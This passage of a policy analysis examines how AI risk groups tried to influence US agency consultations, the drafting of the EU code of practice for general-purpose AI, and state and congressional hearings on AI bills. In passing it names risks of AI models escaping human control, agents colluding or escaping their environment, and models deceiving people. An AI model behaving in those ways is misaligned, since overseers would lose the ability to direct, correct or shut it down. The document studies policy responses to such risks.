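NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks of open models without restricting them for the time being. This advice suited most commenters, who generally supported open models while recognizing some risks. Officials may have listened to the comments without discussing them, or reached the same view independently.

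Those comments did not represent public opinion well. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23 percent supported making powerful AI models open and 47 percent opposed it. AI risk groups that want limits on open models therefore had more support in the poll than in the consultation, although the word "powerful" in the question may have increased that support.

NIST's consultations are easier to comment on because the agency often publishes a draft. In July 2024 its AI Safety Institute released draft guidelines for preventing people from misusing advanced models, for example to develop biological weapons, and accepted comments until September. A second draft in January 2025 had more on testing, biological and cyber risks, and open models. The institute said it made these changes in response to comments. But the guidelines dealt with deliberate misuse, so a commenter who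 feared that AI would escape human control had little text to suggest changes to.

### Federal requests since the Action Plan responses

In April 2025, NITRD asked in the Federal Register for ideas on federal AI research over the next three to five years, and promised to consider the Action Plan responses as well. IAPS had already used its Action Plan response to ask OSTP to list critical AI security technologies in the next version of the federal AI research plan, so its request reached the officials responsible without a second submission.

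In September 2025 OSTP asked the public to identify, by October 27, federal rules that "hinder the development, deployment, and adoption" of AI. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the request and praised the Action Plan. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, told OSTP to withdraw the request and return to protecting people from harm.

An AI risk group would have had trouble answering OSTP's question, because the federal government had few binding rules on advanced AI to defend and a proposal for new ones would not have addressed what was asked. The group could have argued that unreliable AI also hinders adoption and that safety standards would help, which would have given officials a point they could use. EPIC instead put on record its objection to the whole consultation.

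Agencies asked narrower questions in 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services asked for views on speeding up the use of AI, and later on using it in early clinical trials. The Commerce Department took responses until March 9 on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This request came closest to the concerns of AI risk groups. IAPS could have reused, almost word for word, its 2025 proposal to test whether agents collude. ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence would have been much harder to fit in, but a paragraph on agents that escape their environment would have been relevant. A consultation of this kind may draw only dozens of comments, in which case a careful letter would be more likely to be read than it was among 10,068.

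## Submissions to the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but doesn't specify which dangers to test for or who should do the testing. Article 56 leaves such details to a code of practice and made the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, responsible for getting it written. The code included more of what AI risk groups wanted than the White House's AI Action Plan did, but several of the code's drafters already shared the groups' concerns.

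### Who could take part

In the summer of 2024 the AI Office held an open consultation on what the code should cover and invited applications to help draft it. The consultation drew 427 replies. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) lists model providers, other companies, academics, civil society and copyright holders among the respondents, and says almost 1,000 organizations and individuals applied to help draft the code.

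The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set the conditions for joining. Every organization had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society organizations needed a physical presence there and had to show that they represented people the code would affect. Academics, independent experts and expert organizations could be based anywhere if they could prove expertise in at least one of the code's topics.

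These conditions suited professional groups better than volunteers. MIRI, in Berkeley, might have qualified as an expert organization. A PauseAI member without relevant publications, qualifications or work experience could not have joined alone, and a European chapter would have had to show whom it represented. A letter campaign would have been nearly useless because only participants and official observers received the surveys on the later drafts. More people could write to the opening consultation, but under the Commission's handbook, officials were supposed to analyze coordinated replies separately.

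### How thirteen experts wrote the code

The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures to reduce them, and companies' internal governance. The chairs had to declare their interests and could have no financial stake in the outcome. Participants could join as many groups as they liked.

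After each draft the groups met online, and participants had about two weeks to comment in writing. The survey form for the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), set a deadline of noon on November 28. The chairs received 354 replies and issued a second draft on December 19, three weeks after the deadline. The second draft drew 336 replies. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced the third draft on March 11, with comments due by March 30. The Act had called for a finished code by May 2, but the Commission did not publish it until July 10.

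The AI Office asked the chairs to "synthesise" the submissions into a code that reflected them "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. The chairs did not have to reply to anyone individually or explain why they had rejected a suggestion. The terms of the opening consultation provided only for a summary of the combined results, with no direct quotations from respondents. COMMUNIA, a copyright reform group, reproduced those terms in its reply, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act*.

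The chairs called the feedback "extremely helpful, resulting in substantial changes" in both the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Participants could compare the drafts to see what had changed, but they usually could not tell whose comment had led to a change. Unlike a US agency, the chairs could ignore a serious objection without risking defeat in court, although the Commission and the member states could reject the whole code.

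Model providers also had private workshops with the chairs. The AI Office said in its call that this was because the code was mainly addressed to providers. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which attendees may share what was said but not who said it. The European Commission promised to send every participant high-level minutes.

### The AI risk groups and their requests

At least four organizations concerned with large-scale risks from advanced AI followed the drafting to the end: SaferAI and CeSIA, which are French AI safety nonprofits, and The Future Society and Pour Demain, which are think tanks with a wider interest in AI policy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also followed the process closely, and its head of European policy, Risto Uuk, criticized the pressure on the Commission to weaken the rules. PauseAI does not appear to have published a submission.

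These groups concentrated on how companies should assess their models and who should see the results. None seems to have used the code to ask for a halt to AI development, which the chairs had no power to order. On July 4, 2025, SaferAI, CeSIA, The Future Society and Pour Demain signed a joint letter asking the Commission to make companies publish their safety plans and risk reports. They were joined by authors who wanted to know whether AI companies had trained models on their books. The letter was published in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025).

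The Future Society's Amin Oueslati also worried that the Commission would weaken the code to collect signatures. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), he and Paul Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, explained that the Commission could give the code general validity in the EU whether or not companies signed, and could even adopt a stricter version. The threat to do so would have been more credible if the Commission's leaders had not wanted the signatures so badly.

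Some of the drafters were already concerned about catastrophic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical measures, is one of the best-known computer scientists to warn that AI could escape human control, and he signed FLI's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that has long studied the dangers of advanced systems. The chairs had to be independent, and the AI Office chose them for their expertise.

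### Three provisions, from draft to final text

AI risk groups cared about loss of control, external evaluation and public transparency, and all three remained in the final text in some form. The table compares the last draft with the final safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Still one of four, defined as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
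| External evaluation | Outside assessment of risks before release, with exceptions for models considered safe enough | Outside testing of models, except where a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| Public transparency | Publication of information about systemic risks where this is needed to assess or reduce them | Publication of summaries of safety plans and model reports, under a similar condition |

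The first draft of the code already included loss of control, which the second draft called "loss of human oversight". The risk then stayed on the required list, while rights groups were failing to get discrimination included on it.

*EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft by Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It also argued that without a scientific consensus, a developer cannot prove that it took proper care. The second argument is serious even for people who think the danger is real, because if nobody agrees on how to test for loss of control, a company could run a weak test and report that its model passed. AI risk groups could reply that this is a reason to develop better tests, and that a developer with no way to measure a danger should be more careful about releasing the model.

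Loss of control would probably have been listed without any submissions from AI risk groups. Lawmakers had mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the Act's preamble, in a passage about the risks of general-purpose models, and some drafters were already concerned about it. Several large AI companies also had voluntary safety policies covering some of the same dangers, so the listing burdened them less than a new category would have. The groups' comments may still have helped keep it there, but the public record doesn't show that the comments were needed.

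A signatory must decide in advance how much of each listed systemic risk it will accept, then compare its test results with that standard before going ahead with a model. This is much weaker than the licensing system ControlAI proposed to the White House, because the company sets the standard itself. The AI Office can question the standard but does not issue a permit.

The sides were further apart on external evaluation. A nonprofit representative told the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had pushed back against it, though much less than against the copyright rules. CAIDP, an AI and rights policy group, had asked for independent oversight and for risk assessments of all general-purpose models before release. The Future Society and Pour Demain joined rights groups in warning that external evaluators would examine only the risks a company had chosen to identify,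 and so might never look at a danger the company had missed.

The final chapter only partly addressed that concern. Outsiders must evaluate a model for the four listed risks unless an exception applies, so a company cannot avoid a test for loss of control by leaving that risk off its own list. But the third draft had called for outside risk assessments that included testing the model, while the final text mainly requires the tests. A company can therefore hire outsiders to measure whether its model tries to deceive people, then decide for itself whether the results are acceptable. The Partnership on AI, which took part in the drafting, welcomed the code in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* and listed external evaluation of some models among its contents.

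Commission officials told participants at an online meeting on July 3, 2025, that they had deleted the public transparency provisions because these had no legal basis in the AI Act. In the July 4 letter, SaferAI and the other signatories asked the Commission to go back to the second or third draft. They argued that people exposed to a danger without their consent should be able to learn about it, and that publication would add little burden for companies, since they had to write the reports for the AI Office anyway.

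Their legal argument was less convincing. They relied partly on Article 95, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct rather than the code of practice. They also cited Article 56, which says the code should cover the "documentation" of how companies manage systemic risks. That supports a duty to keep records and perhaps to give them to the AI Office, but the article doesn't mention the public.

Six days after the letter, the Commission published a code that included a duty to publish summaries. Officials may have restored some of what they had cut, or their presentation may have exaggerated the cut. The letter may have helped, but members of the European Parliament were making the same complaint that week. The duty applies only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company that sees no such need could publish very little unless the AI Office disagrees. Companies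 can also remove commercially sensitive details.

The CAIDP had a different complaint about openness in the third draft. It said the general transparency section required providers to disclose only their "contact details" to the public. That section covers technical documentation, which providers give to the AI Office on request and to companies that build products on their models. Under the final code, providers still share this documentation with officials and business customers but do not have to publish it.

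### Rights risks in an optional appendix

The largest public dispute during the drafting was over which risks companies could ignore. The third draft put risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, in an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* asked Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to add these risks to the required list. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, The Future Society, Pour Demain and David Evan Harris, the former Meta employee who had testified to the US Senate.

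The chairs had given three reasons for the appendix, which the signatories tried to rebut:

- The chairs wanted compliance to be easy for companies that already had safety policies. The signatories replied that only one of the company policies the chairs had cited made a serious attempt to deal with human rights and child abuse material.
- The chairs said that rights risks appear more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model, so companies that build the products could handle them better. The signatories answered that the way a company trains a model can create those risks, and that the Act makes the model's provider responsible regardless of who else has duties.
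- The chairs read the Act as covering only risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities. The signatories pointed to its references to fundamental rights and to harm from a model's wide reach.

The Act's definition makes the last disagreement hard to settle. It begins with risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which supports the chairs, and then mentions effects on fundamental rights. The European AI Office presented the two parts as alternatives when it explained the definition to prospective participants in 2024, which supports the rights groups. The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also publicly objected to the chairs' reading in March 2025.

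The signatories said that listing loss of control while leaving out fundamental rights could mislead companies about their duties, but they did not ask the chairs to remove loss of control. AI risk groups could support the letter without giving up their own aims, and two did. If the chairs had insisted on a short list, advocates of the two causes might have competed for places on it.

The rights groups got part of what they wanted in the final code. Companies must now consider risks to fundamental rights, such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, when they look for systemic risks beyond the four listed ones. If a company decides that none of these is a systemic risk of its model, it does not have to test for them, but it must always assess loss of control, which is one of the four.

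### Unequal access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, by the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. It reports that 15 of the companies listed for the provider workshops, nearly half, were from the US. About 350 other organizations had to rely mainly on large online meetings, where they submitted questions beforehand and voted on which ones the organizers should take. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. According to the report's sources, the AI Office never gave participants the promised minutes of the provider workshops.

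The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants but didn't get one, so its secretary general wrote down names from the screen to look for allies. Civil society organizations got their own workshop after the third draft, but one of them said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Another representative feared that staying would help "rubber stamp" the result, but stayed because the minimum standards might fall further if critics left.

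Google also complained, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the plenary, but headcount is a poor measure of access, since a company in a small workshop can tell the chairs what it would refuse to sign and answer their questions directly. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain described the arrangement more generously as a compromise that gave civil society a role the Act did not guarantee and gave providers direct access.

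In lobbying papers sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should be an optional risk, and the third draft of the code made it optional. Corporate Europe Observatory took the identical wording as proof that the companies had coordinated. Coordination seems likely, though both companies could have copied the wording from a trade association. It is less clear whether the papers caused the change, since the chairs gave their own legal reasons for it.

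Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, which had promised providers separate workshops from the beginning. The Commission could more plausibly have argued that companies needed extra meetings because they would have to follow the code.

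The consultants who supported the drafting drew a separate complaint. The AI Office had hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, and insiders said the consultants sometimes reviewed or summarized the written submissions. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and the Centre had large technology companies among its paying members. In June 2025, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two watchdogs would complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the watchdogs that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. None of the evidence shows that a consultant distorted a summary, but if the chairs saw only a summary of a small group's detailed comment, the group would have had no way to check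 the summary.

### The last weeks

On June 30, 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few leading US companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on July 9, in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, that a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament had sent the Commission written questions about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. The group included Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and Axel Voss, a German conservative. They asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the changes even though most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

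The Commission's explanation for cutting the transparency provisions was the legal one it had given on July 3. This does not address the charge about access, because even if officials were right about the law, they could have sent the text to everyone at the same time. According to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Virkkunen defended the finished code in general terms, saying that stakeholders had helped design it and that it met their needs.

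Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and another critic, Michael McNamara, welcomed the final text as a compromise. Benifei said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model providers had received enough concessions to have no excuse for ignoring it. Industry was not fully satisfied either. Twelve European digital associations had described the third draft as "encouraging - but still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, and the European branch of CCIA called the final version too prescriptive.

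### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code around the start of August 2025. According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a participant's account of the drafting, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing by July 30. Amazon, IBM and some smaller companies also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one of most interest to AI risk groups.

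Meta refused to sign the code. It had announced this decision in February, months before the final text was available, and had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, but they must show in some other way that they meet the same legal duties, and may have to answer more questions from the AI Office.

The signatures strengthened the AI risk groups' position somewhat. OpenAI and Google agreed in writing to test for loss of control, so they can no longer easily tell European officials that such testing is unreasonable. But a signatory can withdraw, and the AI Office had no power to fine providers for breaking these rules in their first year. Under the European Commission's schedule, it could begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026, for new models and a year later for models already on the market.

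### Later consultations on the AI Act

While the chairs were finishing the code, the Commission consulted separately on guidelines about which models and companies the rules cover. In April 2025 it suggested that a model might count as general-purpose if its developer had used more than 10^22 operations to train it. The guidelines it issued in July raised this to 10^23, which spared some smaller developers. AI risk groups had less reason to object, because the presumption of systemic risk still began at 10^25. The Act counts all the computation used to train a model toward that threshold, so the loophole described in the invented comment to the Commerce Department, in which a company splits its training into several runs, would have been much smaller in Europe.

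In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act itself, as part of a package to simplify digital law. This moved the argument from the chairs back to elected politicians. Rights groups objected in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* that the process was inadequate and that all three EU institutions wanted to weaken protections. They also objected to the Commission's plan to delete Article 49(2), under which a company that decides its AI system is not high-risk must still register it publicly. Parliament and the member states both opposed the deletion too.

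The revised law entered into force on July 27, 2026, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, a serious defeat for groups that had opposed any weakening. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. A year before lawmakers adopted this ban, rights groups had failed to get the code to require companies to test for both harms in every case. The letters about the code may have helped keep attention on these harms, though politicians had many other reasons to act.

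In the spring of 2026, the Commission held a technical consultation on a draft regulation setting out how it would evaluate general-purpose models and conduct cases against their providers. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), submitted for FLI, commented on the arrangements under Articles 92 and 101 of the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

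This regulation bears directly on the weakness in the code's rules on external evaluation. Under the code, a company looks for its own evaluators and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while Article 92 lets the Commission choose the experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. How quickly a company must grant access and how much the experts may see could matter more to AI risk groups than another sentence about loss of control. Anyone can comment on such a draft through the Commission's website, without applying for a seat as participants in the code had to, but the Commission does not have to reply.

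## How legislative hearings take testimony and whether it changes bills

Legislators, like the European Commission, don't have to respond to the comments they receive, but they can change a bill on the same day they hear an objection. In most US states, a volunteer can testify without qualifications or an invitation. How long the volunteer can speak, and whether the bill can still be amended by then, depend on the state and the committee chair.

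### From introduction to vote in California

The legislator who introduces a California bill is called its author. A bill often also has a sponsor, an outside organization that helps write and promote it, as Encode did for SB 53. A committee must normally wait 30 days after a bill is introduced to hear it, so that people have time to read it. Most bills go first to one or two policy committees, which specialize in a subject, and then to the Appropriations Committee if they would cost the state money. *Reframing the banning of flavored tobacco in unprecedented times* analyzes seven sessions on two tobacco bills, which went before the health and appropriations committees and the Senate floor in 2019 and 2020.

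The chair decides when a committee will hear a bill and can sometimes avoid hearing it at all, in which case the bill usually misses a deadline and dies for the year. The chair can also ask for amendments first, so the bill's author may have made large concessions before any witness speaks.

Organizations also send position letters. A letter can support or oppose the bill, but an organization that writes "oppose unless amended" tells the bill's author which changes would end its opposition. Committee staff read the letters while they write an analysis of the bill. The analysis explains current law, what the bill would change and the arguments on both sides, often quoting the letters. It may also suggest amendments, and it ends with a list of the organizations that registered support or opposition. Individuals often appear there only as a number, so 40 letters from PauseAI volunteers might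 be listed as "40 individuals", while one letter from their group would put the group's name on the list.

Committees usually want letters about a week before the hearing. A letter that arrives later may be left out of the bill analysis, which busy members are more likely to read than the bill itself.

At the hearing, the author presents the bill and introduces the lead witnesses in support, whom the author and sponsor have chosen. Commonly, two lead witnesses speak for about two minutes each, though chairs set their own limits. Other supporters then line up at a microphone and may give only their name, affiliation and position. Opponents follow in the same order, usually after agreeing among themselves who will be their lead witnesses. Members question the author and the lead witnesses, and the committee often votes that day to pass the bill, pass it with amendments or reject it.

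A volunteer who travels to Sacramento may speak for about six seconds. At that rate, a hundred volunteers could finish in ten minutes. Legislators would see how many people cared enough to attend, but the arguments would have to come from the lead witnesses and the letters.

### Colorado and New York

Colorado gives committee chairs less power and the public more time to speak. Since 1988 its constitution has required committees to consider every bill they receive, so a chair can't block a bill by refusing to hear it. Anyone can sign up to speak, usually for two or three minutes, which is enough to explain one objection and perhaps answer a question. A hundred speakers at three minutes each would take five hours, so chairs often shorten the time when a bill draws a crowd. A volunteer near the end of the list may be speaking to tired legislators who have already heard her point many times.

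New York committees usually vote on bills at meetings where no outsiders speak, and hold separate hearings for witnesses. The New York State Senate's *Hearing Report* (2026) describes a January 2026 hearing on a bill about AI in high-risk decisions. Six panels of witnesses represented unions, industry, organizations that use AI, academics and service providers, advocates, and communities. The hearing was partly meant to gather responses that could help legislators adjust the bill. The report, published four months later, listed what each witness wanted. One union, for example, asked for a requirement to notify unions when employers introduce new AI tools.

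### Hearings without a bill, and when the text can change

Committees also hold informational hearings, where members learn about a subject but don't vote. In February 2024 a California Assembly committee held its first on AI since 2018, although members had already introduced more than 30 AI bills that year. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), begins with the chair explaining that the committee would not discuss specific bills. Invited experts spoke first and answered questions, and members of the public spoke at the end.

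One panel discussed how California law should define AI. A witness there could have influenced several bills, since many bills would need a definition. But there was no text to amend, so a detailed objection to one bill would have been unsuited to the discussion.

In California, a bill's text can change at most stages, often without a hearing.

| Stage | Who can change the text | What an outsider can do |
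|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | The author, with the sponsor | Suggest wording, or raise the problem at an informational hearing |
| Before the policy committee meets | The author, often after talks with committee staff | Send a position letter that asks for a specific amendment |
| Policy committee hearing | The author and the committee | Testify |
| Appropriations Committee | The committee, which often announces amendments along with its decision on costly bills | Write to members, or testify before the committee sets the bill aside for that decision |
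| Floor of the first house | The members, by majority vote | Contact members |
| Second house | The author, committees and members, through the same stages | Send new letters and testify again |
| Last days of the session | The author and legislative leaders, who must publish the final text 72 hours before the vote | Contact the author and leaders |
| Governor's desk | Nobody | Ask for a signature or a veto |

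A person who first raises an objection at the hearing has probably missed the best chance to change the bill, because the author and staff have often agreed on amendments by then. If the bill reaches the second house, the person has another chance to change it there.

### Whom Congress invites

Congress also holds hearings with and without a bill, and researchers have used its records to compare the two. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. Federal officials were a quarter of the witnesses, businesses (including farm groups and trade associations) about 17 percent, think tanks and universities about 8 percent, and people who spoke simply as citizens less than 3 percent.

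The chair has the final say over witnesses, although since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Congress now hears about a fifth as many witnesses as it did in the late 1970s.

Ban and colleagues compared what witnesses contribute by counting words associated with analysis in House transcripts from about 1997 to 2016. Federal officials and researchers used the largest share of such words, and citizens and religious groups used the smallest. The difference was modest. An official used about 32 more of these words than a citizen did in testimony of average length (1,923 words). The count doesn't distinguish good analysis from bad analysis that uses the same vocabulary.

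Committees with a bill invited more witnesses from a wider range of organizations. Labor unions, trade associations and membership groups made up larger shares of those witnesses, while federal officials, researchers and corporations made up larger shares when there was no bill. Ban and colleagues think a chair without a bill wants to learn about the subject, while a chair with a bill wants to know who will support or fight it. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025), a summary of their later book, also describes members as more open to diverse views before a committee has advanced a bill.

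LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* summarizes a study of House environmental hearings from 1988 to 2014, which found that committees invited about one more environmental movement organization to hearings on a specific bill than to other hearings. The researchers concluded that committees wanted the groups' expertise. Ban and colleagues' theory suggests that committees wanted to know where the groups stood. A count of invitations can't show which reason mattered more.

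The researchers' main example also does little to show whether committees invite witnesses for their knowledge or their support. At a 2011 hearing on bills to protect tigers, turtles and other species, four of the six witnesses came from organizations the study classed as environmental. A committee would naturally invite wildlife groups to such a hearing for either reason.

Committees also need to know which experts to invite. In 1995 a new Republican House majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and emerging technology. Two House committees had relied on it especially heavily. Ban and colleagues found that these committees' invitations to researchers then fell by at least 24 percent compared with other committees. An AI risk group that can suggest a credible expert at short notice might therefore be useful to a committee with few technical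 staff.

In a draft paper, Dye predicts that academics will make up a larger share of expert witnesses when an issue is new to Congress, because they are more likely to have studied it before it became politically important. On this theory, as the issue matures, other organizations produce analysis in forms that legislators find easier to use, and committees rely less on academics.

### Attempts to trace testimony into law

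None of this research on invitations shows whether testimony affects bills. Burstein's *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014) reports that advocacy had "virtually no impact" on policy change in Congress, but his measure covered only advocacy reported in print. He thought hearings might be different, because policymakers ask for the information and can question those who provide it. Ban and colleagues cite earlier work by Burstein as evidence that information from hearings has affected the content of bills.

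In *From Debate to Statute* (2026), Bosley, Esterling and Park tried to trace the effect of testimony on a 2017 House bill on nuclear waste. They compared two versions of the bill and grouped the differences into nine changes. They then used a language model to look for connections between those changes and 112 statements by 14 speakers at a hearing. The model scored each relevant statement on whether the speaker had raised the point early, added something new and come close to the final text.

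Of 96 relevant pairs of statements and changes, 14 scored highly on all three measures. All the relevant statements concerned technical changes. Speakers' descriptions of a problem seemed to matter more than their exact wording. A witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed allowing temporary waste storage only when a decision on a permanent site was imminent, and the later version of the bill contained a similar condition.

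But this match doesn't show that her testimony changed the bill. The hearing took place on September 26, 2017, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee appears to have approved its amended text on June 28. If so, she may have been discussing a condition that was already in the bill. Bosley and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say researchers still need to validate the model's scores. The method costs less than about ten cents per hearing, so researchers could apply it to thousands of hearings, including the California ones that CalMatters transcribes. They would first need to check when each committee settled its text.

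There is less research on state hearings. Apollonio, Lopipero and Bero (2007), in *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions*, coded testimony from six states. Greater participation was associated with stronger laws, while the use of ideological arguments had no clear relationship with the outcome. Six states are too few to separate the effect of participation from other differences among them. Causation could also run the other way, because a strong bill gives both health groups and tobacco companies more reason to participate.

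*Evidence and argument in policymaking*, another study of state smoking laws, raises some of the same problems. It notes that a state such as Louisiana, with a long tradition of supporting business interests, might resist restrictions no matter how much scientific evidence its legislators heard. Like studies of agency dockets, it also does not capture private lobbying.

Position letters have a rough equivalent in Congress, where members write to one another to recruit support for bills and sometimes mention which groups endorse them. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) found that endorsements from well-connected groups helped attract cosponsors early in the process. Later, the number of organizations mattered more, and bills with more endorsements were more likely to pass. This suggests that a long list of supporters in a staff analysis could help a bill, particularly if it includes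 groups that legislators already know. But organizations may also prefer to endorse bills that look likely to pass.

### Experts and personal stories

For *Hearing from all sides* (2015), Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues interviewed 862 state legislators by telephone in 2012, about half of those they contacted. Eighty-one percent described testimony as influential to some degree or under some conditions, but only 6 percent said it changed their vote. More often, they said it made them aware of an issue or led them to study it further. Some reported writing or amending legislation as a result.

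Both percentages depend on how the interviewers phrased the question. They asked how testimony influences legislators' decisions, which assumes that it does and may have raised the first figure. They did not ask specifically about votes, so the 6 percent includes only legislators who brought up votes themselves, and a direct question might have produced a higher number.

When legislators explained what made testimony influential, they most often mentioned who gave it, especially credentialed experts. Nearly half mentioned the content, such as accurate information and data. Personal stories came up less often.

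Former legislators interviewed for *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control* said messages about tobacco worked best when people it had harmed delivered them in person, especially people from a legislator's own district. They also valued information from lobbyists but checked it before relying on it.

Perhaps the legislators in the larger survey preferred to describe themselves as persuaded by facts. A story may also make a legislator care about a problem, while an expert helps with the solution. Neither study compared how legislators voted after hearing each kind of witness, so the evidence for choosing between stories and expertise is mostly what legislators believe about themselves.

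AI risk groups are unusual in having no survivors to tell their stories, because the catastrophe they warn about hasn't happened. The closest equivalent is a former employee of an AI laboratory, who has technical knowledge and saw firsthand how a company behaved. Ordinary volunteers lack that background, but they can tell a legislator that they live in the district.

### Witnesses chosen after the decision

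Legislators who have already decided how to vote often choose the witnesses, which is the hardest problem for researchers studying whether testimony changes bills. For example, a chair who intends to pass a bill on AI safety tests might invite three supporters and one critic, and the bill might then pass. A researcher who studied many such hearings would find that bills with mostly supportive witnesses usually pass, even if the testimony had influenced no legislator.

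The New York hearing shows that a chair with a strong position may still invite opponents. Senator Kristen Gonzalez led the hearing and sponsored the bill. She put union representatives first because the committee regarded workers as essential partners, but four industry organizations had the longest panel and used it to criticize the bill. She challenged them with examples of discrimination by AI systems. The exchange may have helped her find weaknesses in the bill, or it may mainly have given her a chance to defend it.

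When anyone may testify, the chair has less control over who speaks, but the speakers select themselves, as commenters on agency rules do. If a legislature assigned speaking slots by lottery, researchers could compare what happened to the requests of people who got a slot with what happened to the requests of people who didn't. None of these studies included such a comparison.

Legislators having already made up their minds may not be the only obstacle to learning from witnesses. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) accept that partisan conflict has contributed to gridlock in Congress, but argue that the solution depends on how well committees can process information about problems and possible remedies.

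Testimony can still matter after legislators have made up their minds, because members who support a bill need reasons to give colleagues and voters, and witnesses can supply them. Moreland-Russell and colleagues cite earlier research in which testimony provided credible material for floor debates, along with one claim that it could shift 30 to 40 votes in the US House. Their own survey gives little reason to expect shifts that large to be common in state legislatures.

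There is a stronger case that testimony affects the details of a bill. A chair determined to pass a reporting rule for AI developers may not care much whether companies have 15 or 30 days to report an incident, and could accept a good argument for either. This would fit the research on agency rules, which found that successful comments mostly adjusted what officials already planned to do.

Hearings also attract press coverage because they give journalists a date, named witnesses and quotations. But the setting does not seem to make a claim much more convincing. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan, 2010) reports many experiments, including national surveys, in which describing a statement as congressional or court testimony rarely changed people's responses significantly. The experiments did not test whether a hearing helps a claim reach people who would otherwise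 not hear it, which is probably the more important benefit for a small group.

An AI risk group could produce better evidence of its influence by sending exact wording to the bill's author and the committee before staff write their analysis. The published versions of the bill would then show whether and roughly when the wording was added. The group would still have to ask the author's staff whether someone else had suggested it first.

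## Testimony on state and city bills about advanced AI

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law since September 2025, while Congress has passed none. AI risk groups helped write the California bills, which gave them more influence over the text than a witness gets from brief testimony. New York legislators have since held two long hearings on other AI bills. The first dealt mostly with harms that AI already causes, and the second opened with warnings of human extinction.

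### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were Encode; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy.

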